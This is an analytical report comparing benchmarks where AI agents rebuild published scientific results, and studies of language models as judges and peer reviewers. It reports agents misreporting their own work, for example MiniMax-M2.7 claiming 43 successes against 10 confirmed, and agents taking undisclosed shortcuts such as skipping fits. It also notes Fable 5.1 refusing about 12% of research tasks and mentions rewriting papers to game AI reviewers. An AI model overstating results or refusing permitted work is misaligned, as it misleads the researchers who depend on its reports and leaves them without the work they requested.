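Neither PaperBench nor RECLAIM measures how often agents fail on sound papers, because neither lists which published numbers are correct. An agent's successes are easier to interpret than its failures. If it writes its own code from the paper and gets the published number without tuning its choices to match, that number is less likely to come from a bug in the original code.

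### A workflow that matched every target

Two months before RECLAIM, Hans and Bilionis (2026) reported a much better outcome in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*. They ran GPT-5.4 in Codex three times on each of four papers, without giving it the authors' code. All four papers apply machine learning to physical systems. Two train neural networks to obey the equations of physics, one recovers an unknown equation from data, and one estimates physical fields and their uncertainty. Across the twelve runs, the agent set itself 158 targets and matched all of them.

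The agent worked under a set of instructions and checking programs that made it prove each result:

1. It lists the claims it will reproduce and writes down, before judging a result, how close that result has to be.
2. It works on one claim at a time, while a recorder saves its commands and outputs, including those of failed runs.
3. For each result, it records the code, the settings and the passages in the paper that justify them.
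4. The checking programs reject a claim if any of this evidence is missing, or if the output is a direct copy of a figure from the paper.
5. The work counts as finished only when every claim has passed and appears in a written report.

If the agent stopped too soon, it received one of ten prepared messages with instructions to reopen its files and continue. Runs took between 1.2 and 13 hours. In all, the agent discarded and replaced 25 recorded executions, most of them on the two papers about neural networks and equations.

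The score of 158 out of 158 is less impressive than it sounds, because the agent chose both the targets and the rules for passing them. It divided one paper into 8 targets in two of its runs and into 25 in the third, where it counted the panels of a figure separately. For another paper, it used the same type of rule in all three runs for only 5 of 11 claims. For the others, it might require a numerical match in one run and only the right general pattern in another.

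Hans and Bilionis therefore added a stricter test. They picked 13 numerical claims from three of the papers and set fixed error limits based on the accuracy each paper reports. Across the three runs this gave 39 comparisons, and 37 were within the limits. The agent's own rules had accepted the two that failed, one with an error of 4.8% where the limit was 1%, and the other with a coefficient that was 16.4% off where the limit was 10%.

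This second test is better evidence than the first, and its result is still very good. But the limits were fairly wide, and the agent could pass without matching the printed number. In three runs of one experiment, the error in an estimated coefficient was 7.3%, 0.14% and 0.014%, and all three passed. The papers do not give the random seeds or the sampled training points, so some of this variation is unavoidable.

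### Why both results can be true

The two studies differ in almost everything that affects the success rate. RECLAIM's testers fixed the target for each paper, while the agent in the other study chose its own. That agent used GPT-5.4, one of the models that nearly saturated CORE-Bench, and RECLAIM tested no OpenAI models. The other study's four papers also look easier than RECLAIM's. The agent could complete two of them on a laptop. Three date from 2016 and 2017 and are well known, so GPT-5.4 had probably seen explanations and code for their methods in training. Bilionis is a co-author of the fourth, which may have helped him to recognise it as a suitable case. RECLAIM's papers look like a random cross-section of a recent conference, within limits on cost and access.

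The lenient rules alone cannot explain the gap, since 37 of 39 results also passed the fixed limits. The workflow may have helped, because it forbids RECLAIM's most common agent error, failing to check the method against the paper, and keeps the agent from stopping early. Hans and Bilionis did not run the same model without the workflow, so they cannot say how much it contributed.

By RECLAIM's counts, this remedy could have raised the overall success rate from 18% to at most about 34%, if all 63 runs with an unchecked method had succeeded. Fixing the remaining failures would have required an agent that finds the right experiment, opens the right file and gets the details close enough to reproduce the number. Running GPT-5.4 on RECLAIM's papers with and without the workflow would show how much of the difference comes from the model and how much from the evidence it has to produce.

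## Rebuilding results in other sciences, and testing claims on new data

It is often hard to tell why a rebuilt machine-learning experiment misses its target, because training a neural network takes a lot of computing and gives a slightly different result each time. By contrast, the main results of a typical economics or political science paper are tables of regression coefficients, which estimate how much one quantity changes with another. An ordinary computer can usually calculate these from a data file and get the same answer every time. If an agent gets a different coefficient from the paper's, the most likely reason is that it made a different choice somewhere in the analysis.

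### Social-science tables without the authors' code

Kohler and colleagues gave agents 48 such papers. The Institute for Replication, which coordinates researchers who check published social science, had already classified all 48 as fully reproducible with the authors' own code. RECLAIM's papers had no such confirmation. The test works as follows:

1. A language model reads the paper and writes a description of the data, variables and regressions, without any results. It also copies each table and blanks out the numbers.
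2. An agent receives the description, the empty tables and the authors' data, but not the paper, the code or the results. It writes a Python program for each table and fills in the numbers.
3. A fixed rule compares every cell with the original.
4. Another agent, which can see everything, compares the two programs and looks for the cause of each mismatch.

The best agent was GPT-5.4 in an open-source scaffold called OpenCode. Of the coefficients it produced, 91% had the same sign as the original. The same model in another scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, came last with 75%, not much better than the 68% an agent would get by calling every coefficient positive.

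Kohler and colleagues also measured how far each agent's coefficients were from the originals, in units of the original standard error (the typical amount by which an estimate varies from sample to sample). The best agent got over 80% of its coefficients within 1.96 standard errors, and the worst got more than half. This tolerance can be very generous. If a paper reports an effect of 8 with a standard error of 4, anything from about 0.2 to 15.8 passes. The strongest agents matched more than 40% of coefficients exactly after rounding. No agent averaged an A or B on more than 63% of papers, or an A on more than about a fifth.

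These rates exclude the cells that agents left empty. The share of empty cells ranged from 10% for Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code to 34% for the open-weight model GLM-5 in OpenCode. If empty cells count as failures, GPT-5.4 in OpenCode is no longer the best agent at the level of whole papers.

Memorization probably doesn't explain much of the agents' success. The agents wrote Python, while none of the original programs were in Python alone. Kohler and colleagues also tried ten other papers, five of them published after the models' training data ended, and found no significant difference between the newer and older ones, though ten papers are too few to rule out an effect.

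The agents were less consistent than their grades suggest. Kohler and colleagues ran two of the agents three times each on 20 papers. More than 80% of tables stayed within one letter grade across the runs, but 25% to 32% of paired coefficients differed by more than 1.96 standard errors. Given the same instructions and data, the same model had often done a substantially different analysis.

### Choices that papers leave open

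Agents have room to do different analyses partly because of underspecification in the papers. Kohler and colleagues give three examples:

- A dataset records each politician's party as a number, and 200 means Democrat. The paper doesn't mention this. Claude Code assumed that 100 meant Democrat and got a C for the table, while GPT-5.4 in OpenCode assumed 200 and got a B.
- In another dataset, the codes A4 and A5 indicate support for the Democrats. Claude Code used A1 and A2.
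- A third paper reports an F-statistic, a test statistic that comes in several versions, without naming the version. Claude Code used the default in a Python library. GPT-5.4 in OpenCode worked out the version that the authors' software had used.

None of these omissions makes a published result wrong. Readers don't need to know which number stands for "Democrat" to understand the finding, which is probably why the authors left it out, but anyone who writes the program again has to choose one.

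Kohler and colleagues attribute the largest share of mismatches to the original papers, whose descriptions were incomplete or differed from the code. Errors by the agents come second. Missing data and mistakes in the extracted description account for much of the rest.

This division is uncertain because a language model assigned the causes. When people reviewed 49 mismatches, they agreed with the assigned cause in 33, were unsure about 10 and rejected 6. Two reviewers of the same 27 cases gave the same answer about the cause in only 13. The division also depends on which model assigns the causes. On 334 mismatches from a ten-paper subset, GPT-5.4 attributed 33% to the agent and Claude Opus 4.6 attributed 45%. The gap was about the same for GPT models' work as for other models' work, so bias towards related models probably doesn't explain it.

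| Model and scaffold | Coefficients filled in (all papers) | Mismatches blamed on the agent by GPT-5.4 (subset) | Mismatches blamed on the agent by Claude (subset) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, OpenCode | 86% | 16% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 88% | 23% | 21% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, Codex CLI | 77% | 23% | 41% |
| GPT-5.4, Codex CLI | 84% | 39% | 45% |
| GLM-5, mini-SWE-agent | 84% | 36% | 54% |
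| GLM-5, OpenCode | 67% | 40% | 56% |
| GPT-5.4, mini-SWE-agent | 79% | 50% | 68% |

Both judges attributed mismatches to the agent least often for GPT-5.4 in OpenCode and Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code. As agents improve, gaps in the papers should therefore account for a growing share of the remaining mismatches. However, better agents also guess more of the missing details correctly, and a correct guess leaves no mismatch. A successful rebuild is therefore poor evidence that the paper's description was complete. An editor checking for completeness would probably learn more by having several agents rebuild the result independently and seeing where they disagree.

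Kohler and colleagues propose treating the code as the record of what the researchers did and the paper as the explanation of why. They also want agents to check that the two agree. This check is essential because the code may contain a mistake, like the swapped labels in the tutoring example.

### Twelve analyses of the same stars

An agent can also make mistakes when the paper contains the information it needs. Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe such a case in *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge*. They had agents rebuild a 2022 astronomy paper by Rix and colleagues, which found that stars with few heavy elements cluster around the centre of the Milky Way. It reported that these stars spread over about 2.7 kiloparsecs (one kiloparsec is roughly 3,260 light years).

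Every run recovered the clustering, but the runs did not agree with the published numbers. The selection rules in the paper, for instance, gave the agents nearly 30,000 stars, while the published analysis used about 18,000 to 20,000. Wang and colleagues identified three choices that the paper's method did not settle:

- which stars to include (three options)
- whether to leave out the part of the sky near the plane of the galaxy (two options)
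- whether to correct a known bias in the distance measurements (two options)

The bias comes from the Gaia space telescope, which measures a star's parallax, the tiny shift in its apparent position as the Earth moves around the Sun. A star's distance in kiloparsecs is 1 divided by its parallax in milliarcseconds. Gaia's parallaxes come out slightly too small, and astronomers usually correct this by adding a constant, here 0.02 milliarcseconds. For a star with a measured parallax of 0.125 milliarcseconds, this changes the distance from 1/0.125 = 8.0 kiloparsecs to 1/0.145 = 6.9 kiloparsecs.

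The options combine into 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 analyses. Wang and colleagues specified all twelve in advance, hid the published value from the agents, and checked for a match only after every analysis had finished. The results ranged from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs. One analysis, which used the whole sky and corrected the parallaxes, gave about 2.70.

The paper gives the correction of 0.02 and cites the study behind it. The agents had read this, but did not realise that the correction should affect the distances in a later step. They realised it only after the twelve results showed how much the correction mattered. An astronomer would probably have seen it immediately, so this part of the failure is due more to the agents than to the paper. The range also overstates how much experts would disagree, because half of the analyses left out the correction.

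The experiment shows why a matching number can be weak evidence. If the twelve results were evenly spaced between 2.16 and 3.53, any published value in that range would lie within 3% of at least one of them. A checker that was free to try all twelve and stop at a match could have "confirmed" 2.4 or 3.1 as easily as 2.7. A match is stronger evidence if the checker commits to one analysis beforehand. Even then, a match doesn't show that the checker made the same choices as the authors, or that those choices were right.

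A mismatch is equally hard to interpret. An agent that picked one of the twelve analyses at random would have missed the published value eleven times out of twelve, even if the paper contained no error. The main finding, that these stars cluster around the centre, did not depend on the exact value.

Wang and colleagues studied only one quantity in one paper this closely, and they do not name the models they used. They also audited 13 astronomy papers from *Nature* and found that 11 left open at least one choice between the data and the reported result. This standard is demanding, since a paper fails if it leaves a single choice open. Some of the problems may also come from garbled text extraction or missing supplements, and Wang and colleagues warn that the problems they list are not necessarily errors. For example, one paper predicts an orbital period of 54.7433 days for a planet and reports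 a measured period of 54.76992 days. The difference is 133 times the measurement's margin of error, but it has an ordinary physical explanation.

### What experts saw in the agents' work

A year earlier, Ye, Yuan and colleagues (2025) had tested agents on 20 astrophysics papers in *ReplicationBench*. They divided the papers into 111 tasks, most of them written by an author of the relevant paper. The easiest tasks, such as counting the stars in a Gaia table that meet four conditions, would take an expert a few minutes, and the hardest weeks. The agents received the data and a copy of the paper with the answers removed, and had up to six hours. The best model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, scored 22% on average.

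That score is now mainly of historical interest, but Ye and colleagues also asked astrophysicists to read records of what the agents had done. *candid thoughts on ReplicationBench* (2025), by the project's lead researcher, quotes some of their comments. One agent misused a standard program for analysing the light of galaxies, and measured how well a model fitted over a range that left out some of the features being fitted. Another skipped a fit and estimated the answer by eye. A third gave up because it could not find a value that it should have inferred from several passages in the paper. As with the parallax correction, the agent had the information but did not combine it.

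Mistakes like these spread because later results in a paper often depend on earlier ones. This is one reason the best of an agent's three attempts scored much higher than its average attempt.

The lead researcher found that agents were generally open about shortcuts. For example, they noted in the code that they had skipped a step, so a non-specialist could catch the most obvious shortcuts. But *candid thoughts on ReplicationBench* mentions many other errors that the researcher could not spot without the specialists' help.

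### Running simulations in specialist software

The newest and broadest of these tests, *PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu, Sun and colleagues, October 2026), sets 93 tasks from 93 papers in 12 research areas, including antennas, photonics (devices that control light), chemistry, materials, biology and robotics. An agent has to rebuild a key experiment in software that researchers in the field use, such as a program that simulates how light passes through a grating. The agent can see the published values, but it must produce evidence for its own result, such as simulation logs and a record showing that the calculation reached a stable answer.

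When the agent finishes, the testers delete its results and run its program again on a clean system. They grade only what this second run produces, against a rubric with a median of 38 criteria per task. The criteria fall into three stages:

- **Modelling:** the agent has set up the right physical system with the right settings.
- **Execution:** the simulation has run properly and left the required records.
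- **Validation:** the analysis of the output supports the paper's claim.

A task counts as fully reproduced if it earns more than 90% of the points.

| Model | Average score | Fully reproduced | Modelling | Execution | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.1% | 14.0% | 72.7% | 69.4% | 52.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.2% | 12.9% | 71.0% | 69.9% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.1% | 9.7% | 69.9% | 71.2% | 45.3% |
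| Claude Opus 5 | 52.5% | 7.5% | 67.0% | 67.2% | 47.8% |
| Average of all ten models | 49.3% | 8.6% | 62.7% | 61.8% | 42.9% |

(Fable 5.1 refused about 12% of the tasks, and Opus 5 did those instead.)

GPT-6 Astra fully reproduced 13 of the 93 tasks in PaperBenchX, and there were 71 that none of the ten models fully reproduced. These failures are very weak evidence against the papers, because an expert had first written a working program for each task and the testers had run it from scratch on the same system. PaperBenchX therefore separates the agents' ability from problems in the papers better than RECLAIM does.

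Validation is the weakest stage for every model, partly because it depends on the other stages. An agent that builds the wrong antenna, for example, will also get the wrong radiation pattern. But Wu and colleagues found that validation often failed even when those stages had gone well. Of the 304 attempts that scored at least 80% on both modelling and execution, only 53 counted as full reproductions. In one task involving a component that passes light between an optical fibre and a chip, GPT-6 Astra got full marks for execution but 41.9% for validation. The simulation ran without trouble, but its output did not adequately support the paper's result.

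So a simulation can run smoothly and still represent the wrong system. Taking more steps did not reliably raise scores. Fable 5.1 averaged 113 steps per task and scored almost as well as GPT-6 Astra, which averaged 349, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash averaged 373 and scored 45.5%. Wu and colleagues suspect that early decisions, such as how to set up the model, matter more than the number of steps.

The 14% partly reflects a strict cut-off, since a submission that earns 85% of the points counts as a failure. GPT-5.6 Sol graded the criteria that fixed checks could not, including those for its own work. Average scores varied widely by field, from 34% for radio-frequency filters to 84% for computational materials science.

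### Testing a claim on new data

*ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Soós and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can replicate a study on new data. It uses 39 claims from the social and behavioural sciences that human teams had already retested under the DARPA programme that produced the human replication rates given near the start of this report. The new data met the team's criteria for success for 20 of the claims and did not for the other 19. An agent that approves every claim would therefore get only about half of the verdicts right, whereas it would get a perfect score on a benchmark of sound papers.

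In the benchmark, the agent follows the steps a human team takes. It extracts the claim and method from the paper, searches the web for suitable new data, writes a plan, runs the analysis and decides whether the claim held up. Nguyen and colleagues tested four OpenAI models, all from 2024 or 2025, so the results probably understate what current agents can do.

| Step | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini | o3 | GPT-5 |
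|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting the claim and method (score) | 58 | 63 | 61 | 64 |
| Finding at least one needed data source | 58% | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Finding all needed data sources | 11% | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| Planning the replication (score) | 77 | 69 | 84 | 79 |
| Running the analysis (score) | 80 | 69 | 95 | 95 |
| Interpreting the output (score) | 82 | 87 | 95 | 91 |
| Reaching the human team's verdict | 62% | 49% | 67% | 77% |

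Finding data was the clearest weakness. The search was tested on 19 studies whose new data were available online. In only three of the 19 studies, GPT-5 found every source the human team had used. On average, 7% of the links it returned were correct. The scoring was lenient in counting any page on the right website, but harsh in giving no credit for a different dataset that might have tested the claim equally well.

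Scores on the later steps are much higher because a failed search did not affect them. Nguyen and colleagues gave every agent the right data after the search, and in the main test they also supplied the analysis code. GPT-5 therefore reached its 77% success rate without having to find the data, which was the hardest step. When it had the data but not the code, it agreed with the human verdicts less often. Nobody has yet measured how often an agent reaches the right verdict using data it found itself.

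The scores for planning, running and interpreting also depend on the judge, which was GPT-4o. When GPT-5 graded instead, GPT-4o's score for interpretation fell from 82 to 53. The search results and final verdicts are more reliable because they don't depend on a judge in this way.

An agent could run the code without errors and still reach the wrong verdict. In one case, an agent was translating a program from R into Python, and the new version crashed because it never loaded the data. The agent added a line that opened a file called "data_clean", but the original program used "data_clean_5pct". Both files were in the folder, so the program ran without an error message, and the agent reached the wrong conclusion about the claim. If "data_clean" had not existed, the program would have crashed again and the agent might have noticed its mistake.

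The answer key is also limited, because it records only whether one human team's new data showed a statistically significant effect in the same pattern as the original. As the human replication rates showed, using a different criterion can greatly change the share of claims that pass. An agent that disagrees with the human team has usually made a mistake, but an agent that agrees may still be wrong about the claim, because the team may be wrong.

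## Automatic judges compared with human judges

In both PaperBench and RECLAIM, a language model graded each agent's work, so the reported scores are only as good as that model's grading. Grading a replication attempt is a narrower task than scoring a paper's quality. A grader mostly checks facts, such as whether the agent ran the right experiment, and two people who disagree can usually settle it by checking the logs. A referee who gives a paper 6 out of 10 also weighs its novelty and importance, on which experts can reasonably differ. Models agree with people much better when grading replications than when scoring papers.

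### How a judge grades a replication attempt

Human experts needed tens of hours to grade the attempts at a single PaperBench paper, so Starace and colleagues built a judge that costs about $66 per attempt. It grades one rubric item at a time:

1. It reads the paper, the rubric and the item.
2. It ranks the agent's files by how relevant they are to the item, and opens the top ten.
3. It writes down what a correct solution would look like, then describes what the files contain.
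4. It compares the two and passes or fails the item.

For an item about code, the judge receives the source code but not the run log. For an item about results, it receives the log and the output files but not the source code.

JudgeEval tests the automatic judge against people's item-by-item grades of partial replications of five papers. Using o3-mini, the judge had an F1 of 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random guessing. The larger model o1 reached 0.84 at more than twelve times the cost.

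The o3-mini judge scored 0.94 on items about results, 0.82 on items about execution and 0.72 on items about code. This order makes sense, because comparing two numbers is easier than telling whether a program is correct by reading it. The low score on code is a problem for PaperBench, because agents earned most of their points there. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best agent in the main test, scored 35.4% on code items and 0.7% on result items, so its total depends mainly on the decisions that the judge gets wrong most often. Over hundreds of items, wrong passes and wrong failures partly cancel out, but they would not if the judge were consistently too lenient.

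RECLAIM's judge grades the run as a whole. It traces the result back through the logs and checks that the experiment used the right data and settings. If the logs are inconclusive, it can write a small program to recompute a result from the agent's saved outputs, but it does not repeat the experiment. In the SharpZO example, it could calculate accuracy from the saved predictions and the correct labels, then compare it with the accuracy the agent reported.

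A run with only minor deviations still passes with a score of 8, and 52 of the 73 successful runs got that score. The success count therefore depends heavily on which deviations the judge classifies as minor.

### Why F1 scores of 0.83 and 0.82 are not equivalent

Salunkhe and colleagues had three people grade the 396 runs that had started, one person per run, without seeing the judge's grades. If their verdicts are correct, the judge has an F1 of 0.82 at recognising successful runs. This isn't directly comparable with the 0.83 on JudgeEval, which is calculated over rubric items rather than whole runs. An error matters more in RECLAIM, where one wrong verdict can turn a failure into a success, than in PaperBench, where one wrong item hardly changes the score.

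Guessing also scores lower in RECLAIM, because few runs succeed. A judge that tossed a coin for each run would have an F1 of about 0.27. In that respect, RECLAIM's 0.82 is the more impressive figure. It also comes from real agents' runs, while JudgeEval uses replications written from scratch or adapted from the authors' code.

Salunkhe and colleagues do not report the precision and recall behind the 0.82. If both are also 0.82, about 60 of the 73 runs the judge passed were real successes and about 13 were not. The judge would also have missed about 13 real successes, so the true number of successes would still be about 73, even though about 26 verdicts were wrong.

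Other combinations of precision and recall give the same F1 but a different number of real successes. There were about 51 if the judge missed none, and about 105 if it never passed a failed run. The agents' overall success rate by the human graders' standard could therefore be anywhere from 13% to 26%, compared with the judge's 18%.

RECLAIM can't show how often two people would have disagreed, because only one person graded each run. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) measured this for 2,458 yes-or-no criteria applied to AI systems' research reports and coding runs, none of which were replications of papers. Two groups of people working separately gave the same answer for 90.4% of the criteria, and the team then rechecked the disagreements to produce an answer key.

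Peng and colleagues scored each judge by averaging the share of met criteria it passed and the share of unmet criteria it failed. On research reports, the best model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) scored 94.7% and people averaged 94.5%. On coding runs, the best model (GPT-5.4) scored 89.4% and people averaged 90.5%. The best models are therefore about as reliable as trained people on single criteria. The comparison slightly favours the people, since the answer key came from their labels. However, they had removed about 6% of the original criteria as ambiguous or impossible to verify, so an ordinary rubric would probably be harder for both models and people.

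Coding runs resemble replication attempts more closely than reports do, and they were about seven times as long. Weaker judges did much worse on them. Qwen3.5-27B, for example, scored 89.8% on reports but 74.0% on coding runs.

Even an error rate of 10% per criterion can matter when a cut-off decides the outcome. If a PaperBenchX task had 38 equally weighted criteria and the judge had an independent 10% chance of wrongly failing each one, a flawless attempt would miss the 90% cut-off more than half the time.

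### Agents' reports of their own success

Agents' own reports of success are cheaper to collect than a judge's verdicts, but in RECLAIM they overstated the results. Agents claimed success in 128 runs, while the judge confirmed 73. The judge's mistakes cannot explain the whole gap, because its F1 score is compatible with at most about 105 successes.

| Agent | Successes claimed | Successes confirmed |
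|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 43 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 19 | 27 |
| Qwen3.6-27B and Muse Spark 1.2 together | 66 | 36 |

(The confirmed runs are not necessarily among those the agent claimed.)

MiniMax-M2.7 claimed more than twice as many successes as DeepSeek-V4-Flash but achieved little more than a third as many. Discounting every agent's claims by the same percentage would not correct them, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed fewer successes than it achieved.

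An agent can overclaim without intending to deceive. If it trains on 8 images per category instead of 16 and happens to get an accuracy close to the target, it cannot tell from its output that it ran the wrong experiment. A separate judge can catch this by comparing the agent's settings with those in the paper.

### Scoring a paper's quality

Models tend to be generous when they score papers rather than replication attempts. Salunkhe and colleagues cite two examples, both from systems that write papers automatically. Model reviewers gave Agent Laboratory's papers an average of 6.1 out of 10, while human reviewers gave them 3.8. The share of AI-Researcher's papers rated comparable to the human original ranged from 13.64% to 81.82% depending on which model was the judge, so that share reflects the judge more than the papers.

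Models also give ordinary conference submissions higher scores than human reviewers do. Human reviewers at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference, gave an average score of 4.3. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports averages of 7.3 for a GPT reviewer and 6.1 for a Claude reviewer. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) reports 6.8 for GPT and 7.9 for both Llama and Qwen.

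Models also rank papers differently from human reviewers, which is a more serious problem than inflated scores. If a model added three points to every paper, an editor could subtract them. Baumann and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.15 between AI and human scores, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. AI reviewers' scores correlated with each other at 0.49.

*Style over Substance?* (2026) seems to contradict this. On 504 ICLR papers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an "alignment" of 0.882 with human reviewers, higher than the 0.835 that human reviewers had with each other. GPT-5.5 scored 0.811 and Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.791. To calculate alignment, the study puts all scores on a scale from 0 to 1, takes the gap between a reviewer's score and the average of the paper's other human reviewers, and subtracts it from 1. This measure rewards caution, as an invented example with scores out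 of 10 shows:

| Paper | Average of the other reviewers | Human reviewer | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| **Alignment** | | **0.825** | **0.875** |

The model wins even though it gives every paper the same score. Real models' scores are more informative, but they cover a narrower part of the scale than people's scores, as *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) found for 300 ICLR submissions.

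A more informative test is whether the scores pick out the papers that the conference accepted. In *Style over Substance?*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored a randomly chosen accepted paper above a randomly chosen rejected one about 71% of the time, counting ties as half. Baumann and colleagues got the same 71% for AI-written reviews that reviewers had submitted to ICLR and 82% for human reviews, using a detector to tell the two kinds apart. Part of the gap may arise because people wrote most ICLR reviews, so the human average usually combined more opinions. The conference also used the submitted scores to make its decisions, which probably raises both of Baumann and colleagues' figures.

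Models are worse at fine distinctions in quality than at coarse ones. At ICLR, human reviewers gave higher scores to papers selected for talks than to those accepted only as posters. None of the three models in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* reproduced this difference. *Large language models for post-publication research evaluation* (2026) found a similar pattern for published articles. Several models could distinguish expert-recommended articles from the rest, but they struggled to rate how good the recommended ones were. They may have lacked the information to do so, since they worked from titles and abstracts.

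Writing style also affects the scores. Baumann and colleagues had a language model rewrite papers in response to an AI review, without any new research. This raised the AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points. They present such rewriting as a way to manipulate AI review, but an honest author who asks a model to improve a manuscript could get the same benefit.

*LLM-REVal* (2025) found that model reviewers also prefer papers written by models. The team asked people to compare 15 pairs of papers on the same topics, chosen because the model reviewers had most strongly favoured the model-written paper. People preferred the human-written paper in 56.7% of cases and the model-written one in 33.3%. This shows that the model reviewers' preference can be wrong, but the sample is too small and its cases too extreme to estimate how often.

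Most of this evidence comes from machine-learning conferences. *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research* (Reinstein, Klotzbücher and Zhang, 2025) describes a planned comparison using 59 papers from The Unjournal, which pays experts to evaluate research and publishes their evaluations. In the design, GPT-5 Pro rates each paper on the experts' criteria, such as strength of evidence and clarity of writing, and gives an uncertainty range for each rating. Separate ratings could show whether a model judges evidence as well as it judges prose, which an overall score hides. A later phase would use papers whose human evaluations are not yet public, so the model cannot have seen those evaluations in training.

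### AI reviews in conference trials

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial so far, at AAAI-26, a major AI conference. Each of 22,977 papers received one clearly labelled AI review in addition to at least two human ones. The system examined each paper in five passes, covering its story, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance. It could run code to check the mathematics and search the web for related work, and it criticised and revised its own draft. The process cost less than $1 per paper. The AI reviews contained no scores, so the trial tested only their comments.

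Authors and committee members returned 5,834 survey responses, rating reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. They preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors (by 0.67 points) and thoroughness (by 0.48). But they thought the AI reviews overemphasised minor issues more (by 0.38) and contained more technical errors of their own (by 0.22). Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had raised a concern that a human would have struggled to find, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed a point that a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% reported that the AI review had changed their view of the paper.

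These survey responses are opinions rather than verified errors, and they come from people who chose to respond and knew which reviews came from AI. *Review Arcade* (2026) points out that favourable ratings in such surveys may partly reflect how much human reviews vary in quality. Consistently decent AI reviews can get higher ratings on average than human reviews if some of the human ones are careless. Authors favoured the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did, perhaps because the AI reviews gave no score and so could not recommend rejection.

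Baumann and colleagues conclude that current AI systems should not produce paper reviews. Besides the effect of rewriting, they object that AI reviews are too similar to one another. In their simulation with 60 papers, Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 21.7% of papers, while the most common phrase in human reviews appeared for fewer than 1%. A second AI review therefore probably adds less than a second human one. This is a good argument against replacing a panel of people with several copies of a model, but a much weaker one against adding one AI review to the human ones, as AAAI did.

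ICML 2026 ran a randomised trial of rules for reviewers' use of language models, not of AI reviews. In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) compared a complete ban with a policy that allowed reviewers to use the models to understand papers and polish text, but not to judge the work. The acceptance rates were 27.0% and 26.5%, and the average scores were 3.31 and 3.32. Reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5% to 7% longer.

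Both policies prohibited AI judgements, so this result does not show that such judgements leave decisions unchanged. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban reported using a language model anyway, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy reported a use that it did not allow.

### What agreement means when people disagree

A low correlation between AI and human scores could mean that the human scores are noisy, since even a perfect judge's scores would correlate poorly with scores determined mostly by chance. Baumann and colleagues cite a 2021 NeurIPS experiment, which found that whether a paper is accepted depends a lot on which reviewers it gets.

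A rough calculation suggests that noise alone does not explain the low correlation between human and AI scores. If human and AI reviewers responded to the same underlying quality and differed only by independent random errors, the human–AI correlation should be the square root of the product of the human–human and AI–AI correlations. Given the AI–AI correlation of 0.49, the observed human–AI correlation of 0.15 would then require two human reviewers to correlate at less than 0.05, which seems implausibly low. More likely, AI reviewers share preferences that people do not, such as a liking for a certain style.

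Human scores can be wrong. Kim, Deng and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that the testers had inserted. A model that agreed perfectly with those reviewers would have missed the flaw almost every time.

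## Experiments with human teams

Conference reviewers usually read only the paper, which helps explain why they miss mistakes. People who also have the code and data should do better, and an AI system might help them. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, June 2026) reports the largest trial of this idea, led by Brodeur, a founder of one-day "replication games" in which researchers check papers together. Teams with ChatGPT did no better than teams without it and found fewer major errors. In a much smaller trial by Nadgir and colleagues, who repaired CORE-Bench, a newer agent more than halved the time people needed to rerun a paper's code.

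### How the 2024 trial worked

Between February and November 2024, Brodeur and colleagues held seven events for 288 researchers, from master's students to professors. They randomly formed teams of about three people who used the same statistical software (Stata or R) and attended in the same way (in person or online). They then randomly gave each team one of three conditions:

- **Human-only** (33 teams): the team could not use any AI tool.
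- **AI-assisted** (35 teams): the team could use ChatGPT as much or as little as it liked.
- **AI-led** (35 teams): ChatGPT had to do the work. The team uploaded the paper, code and data without reading them. If ChatGPT could not run the analysis, the team could run code on its own computer, but only code that ChatGPT had provided.

The organisers trusted the AI-led teams not to look at the files. All participants became co-authors of the study regardless of how well they did, so they had little reason to cheat or to try especially hard.

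The 12 papers came from leading journals in economics, political science and psychology. The organisers had already rerun the chosen results with only small changes, such as correcting file paths, and knew that the papers contained coding errors. These errors were not yet public, so ChatGPT could not have learned about them in training. One paper was the housing study by Christensen and Timmins, in which the "color" variable was miscoded.

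Another paper asked whether arrests deter terrorism. It describes the outcome as the inverse hyperbolic sine of attacks per person, so countries with no attacks should have a value of 0, but in the data their values were positive. The authors also recorded zero attacks for some countries in years before they joined the European Union. Those values should have been missing, because the source covered only member states. The code runs without an error message despite both mistakes.

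Each team had seven hours to rerun the code to reproduce a few chosen results, list any coding errors, and propose and run two new robustness checks. An error counted as major if it could in theory affect the paper's claim, and as minor if it was harmless and easy to fix, like a missing software package. A robustness check counted as good if it was clear, feasible, new and relevant to the credibility of the method. Rerunning the analysis with a major error corrected also counted.

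ChatGPT ran on GPT-4 at the first two events, and GPT-4o was available from June. The reasoning model o1-preview was available for the last three events but was of little use because it could not open files.

### What the teams found

| Outcome | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
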